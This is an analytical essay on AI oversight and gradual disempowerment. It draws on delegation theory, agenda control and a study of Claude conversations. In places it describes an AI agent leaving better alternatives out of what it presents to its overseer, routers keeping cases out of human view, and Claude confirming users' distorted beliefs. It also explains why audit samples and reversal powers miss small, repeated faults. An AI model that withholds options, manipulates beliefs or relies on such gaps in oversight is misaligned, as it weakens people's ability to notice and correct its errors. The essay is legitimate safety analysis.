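With $e$ at 1, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.98 cuts this benefit by a factor of 25, from $0.5B$ to $0.02B$. So the superior puts less effort into becoming informed when the subordinate is more reliable. An overseer who approves a good model's decisions without checking them may be using her time sensibly, at least if she considers each case separately.

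The parallel isn't exact. One reason to give a subordinate real authority is that he shows more initiative when his superior interferes less. A claims model presumably wouldn't work harder if nobody overruled it, so the insurer would gain only the overseer's time. The superior in the theory also knows how closely the subordinate's interests match hers, whereas the overseer has to estimate how reliable the model is, and the 150 claims on which its confidence was lowest are a poor guide to the other 850.

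An uninformed superior still has some power. In one variant Aghion and Tirole describe, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate proves his project won't harm her. The overseer could similarly refuse to release payments until someone showed that the payments matched the full invoices. But she would first have to suspect a problem with the invoices.

### Who sets the agenda

The subordinate in this theory also chooses which of his findings to report. This gives him something close to agenda control, the power to decide what other people get to vote on. Agenda control can determine the result even if everyone votes freely.

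Suppose three of the insurer's directors have to respond to rising windscreen costs. They could raise premiums, raise the excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays), or switch to cheaper garages.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Premiums | Excess | Garages |
| B | Excess | Garages | Premiums |
| C | Garages | Premiums | Excess |

Different majorities of the directors prefer premiums to the excess, the excess to garages, and garages to premiums. If the directors vote on two options at a time and drop the loser, the person who sets the order can make any of the three win. To get higher premiums, she has them choose between the excess and garages first. The excess wins, and then loses to premiums. This works as long as the directors vote for the option they prefer each time.

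The order wouldn't affect a single overseer with settled preferences, but what was left out would. If an AI agent shows her one plan and she can only approve or reject it, she will approve anything better than doing nothing. If doing nothing is worth 0 to her, she would accept a plan worth 1 even when the agent left out another worth 10. She has more control when the agent offers alternatives, as coding agents sometimes do when they stop to ask a question, though the agent still chooses which alternatives to offer.

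A router has even more influence over the agenda, because most cases never appear on it. Nobody at the insurer decides that surcharges don't matter, because the question never comes up. A human chair who manipulates an agenda usually has a goal that others can guess, but the router only compares estimates of accuracy, so looking for a motive would not help the directors find out what they were missing.

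### People as the machine's subordinates

*Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) uses principal-agent theory to study AI that delegates work to people. In this theory, a principal delegates work to an agent, meaning anyone who acts on another's behalf, who may know more than the principal and want something different. Researchers usually treat the person as the principal and the machine as the agent. The paper reverses these roles and draws on a literature review and exploratory interviews to identify the tensions that result.

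One example from Guggenberger and colleagues is breast-screening software from the company Vara, which assesses mammograms itself when it is very certain and refers the others to a radiologist. According to research they cite, this reduces the radiologist's workload, and the combination is better than either the software or the radiologist alone at both detecting cancer and clearing healthy patients. But they also warn that when an AI system is given the power to delegate, people lose control of the process and it becomes unclear who is accountable.

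If the radiologist is also responsible for overseeing the system, she formally supervises software that directs her daily work. The traditional remedies in principal-agent theory are for the principal to monitor the agent or pay by results. With the software as principal, the hospital would end up monitoring the radiologist. This might improve her reading of the scans she receives, but she would still learn nothing about those the software cleared. Guggenberger and colleagues say that the usual remedies are not enough for AI-to-human delegation. At a minimum, the radiologist would need a regular sample of the cleared scans.

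### From missed faults to a loss that is hard to reverse

Overseers could lose real authority in this way without society becoming disempowered. The best-supported step in the argument is the one from lost overview to missed faults, at least for faults that repeat across many cases, though the support comes more from arithmetic than from experiments.

Going from missed faults to decisions that people cannot contest is a bigger step. A customer whom the insurer has underpaid by £15 can still complain, and a clerk who looked at the invoice would probably correct the payment. The customer still has the right to contest the decision, but nothing prompts anyone to use it. Sometimes outsiders provide the prompt, as parents did in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. Decisions would become impossible to contest only if complaints failed too. That might happen if the same model handled the complaints,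 or if the rules became too complicated for people to follow without AI. Kulveit and colleagues think legal rules could become that complicated.

The insurer could also take back the work fairly easily. At ten minutes each, 850 claims a week would take about 142 hours, which is work for roughly four clerks. It would be harder if nobody knew how to decide a windscreen claim any more. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of skill loss more widely, because people and firms have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace, and may stop investing before the replacement happens. An organisation whose agents make a billion decisions a month could never have people make them all, although it could run fewer agents.

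The power to withdraw the allocation is useful only if someone sees a reason to use it. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without approval and the superior can later reverse his decision at a cost. She does so only when she discovers that the loss is greater than the cost. If reopening a claim takes £40 of staff time, it isn't worth doing to correct a £15 underpayment. But four such underpayments a week come to more than £3,000 a year, and a single correction to the model might stop them all. Someone who looks at one claim at a time would never make that correction. So the power to reverse decisions protects people much better against large, obvious failures than against small, repeated ones.

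Competition may expose some failures, because customers leave an insurer that treats them badly and its rivals have a reason to publicise the problem. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to competitors that give it up. Both could happen, since a company can lose customers over failures they notice and still gain an advantage by saving money on checks they don't notice.

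But the checks need not be expensive. Reading the 600-case audit sample in the earlier example averages 3.6 seconds for each of the organisation's 100,000 cases, which probably wouldn't put a company out of business. The claim that oversight makes companies uncompetitive is much more convincing if oversight means a person approves every decision. However, a 600-case sample would still miss most linked faults.

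A loss of overview would matter to society only if many organisations suffered it at once, and probably in related ways. For example, if every insurer bought the same claims model, a customer whose claim was underpaid would gain nothing by switching. Even then, lost overview would be only a contributing cause of disempowerment. People who understood that AI was replacing their work would still lose their wages, though a better overview might give them more time to respond.

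### Whether people would see it coming

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* sets out the main objections to the thesis. Its author wrote these notes after a couple of days with the paper and calls them very rough. He thinks the convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He considers the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

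His economic objection is that if AI systems earn no wages, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. People could have AI invest on their behalf, and governments could tax whatever AI did earn. People would also keep a good deal of influence over culture, since they would be its paying audience. Because the process would be gradual, society could respond to problems as they emerged, with more knowledge than it has now and AI to help.

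Members of the paper's team replied that this makes people depend heavily on the state, which enforces property rights and collects taxes. Someone who loses her savings can get by if she still has a wage, but not if she was living on the savings. They also objected that treating the economy and culture separately misses how each could make the other worse.

The exchange about governments is the most relevant to overview. The critic asked how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. The reply was that institutions would align their AI systems with the institution, not with whoever was nominally in charge, so those people might keep their formal power but lose their real power. The example was the British tax authority, which still collects money in the King's name although he has almost no say in how the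 government uses it. Another participant pointed out that English kings lost much of their power openly, through rebellion and execution. The example therefore shows that formal and real authority can remain separate for centuries, but it is weaker evidence that they would separate without anyone noticing.

The reply about institutions does not fully answer the point about advisers. A leader could manage with much less overview of her own if an AI adviser reliably warned her about faults nobody had asked about, but if it only answered questions truthfully, she would still need to know what to ask. Summaries of large sets of records have revealed some unexpected problems, but not reliably enough to show which kind of adviser people would have.

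A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* raises a related question about corrigible AI, which acts as part of a larger agent and not as a separate agent. The commenter isn't sure whether Kulveit and colleagues doubt that everyone would get a corrigible AI to represent them, or think that even this wouldn't be enough. The second possibility is harder for an individual overseer to address, because an assistant that served her faithfully could still work from records that another system had selected.

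The critic also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because it would make better decisions than they do. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a superior gives up little by accepting recommendations when $\alpha$ is close to 1. This is a good argument for letting AI decide windscreen claims, and perhaps much else. But $\alpha$ can fall, for instance when garages change their invoices. Somebody has to notice when it does, and people may become less able to do so even while the system gives them more of what they want.

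In the same notes, the critic tries to build a stronger version of the thesis and finds it more convincing than he expected. In this version, AI systems don't seek power but are slightly misaligned, companies gain an advantage by using them anyway, and people come to prefer AI that plays down the danger.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

There is some evidence that people like AI that leads them astray. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of Kulveit's co-authors also worked on it. The study examines what the researchers call situational disempowerment, in which someone's beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

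Claude models rated each conversation for its potential to have these effects. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort a user's beliefs, at about 1 conversation in 1,300. In typical examples, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of an elaborate conspiracy. About 1 conversation in 2,100 showed signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs, and about 1 in 5,600 showed signs that they had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it. These last two rates are probably underestimates, since many people wouldn't return to tell Claude what happened.

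In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their values received one less often, presumably because the researchers treated regret as a sign of such actions. From late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who left ratings had changed.

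They connect their findings to the wider thesis by suggesting that people working with AI will compete with unaided people before AI agents compete with either. If these human-AI teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, more of the economy and culture could drift from those values. The conversations do not test this argument.

The study also provides almost no evidence about allocation. Users chose to bring their problems to Claude, and no model decided which cases they saw. The researchers filtered out purely technical uses of AI tools and examined each conversation separately, so they could not observe someone overseeing an agent over weeks or missing a pattern across its work. A clerk who wrongly believes that the model pays every windscreen claim correctly would count as somewhat disempowered under their definition, because her belief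 is inaccurate. But the researchers looked for conversations in which an AI system misled someone, whereas the clerk is mistaken because of claims that never reached her.
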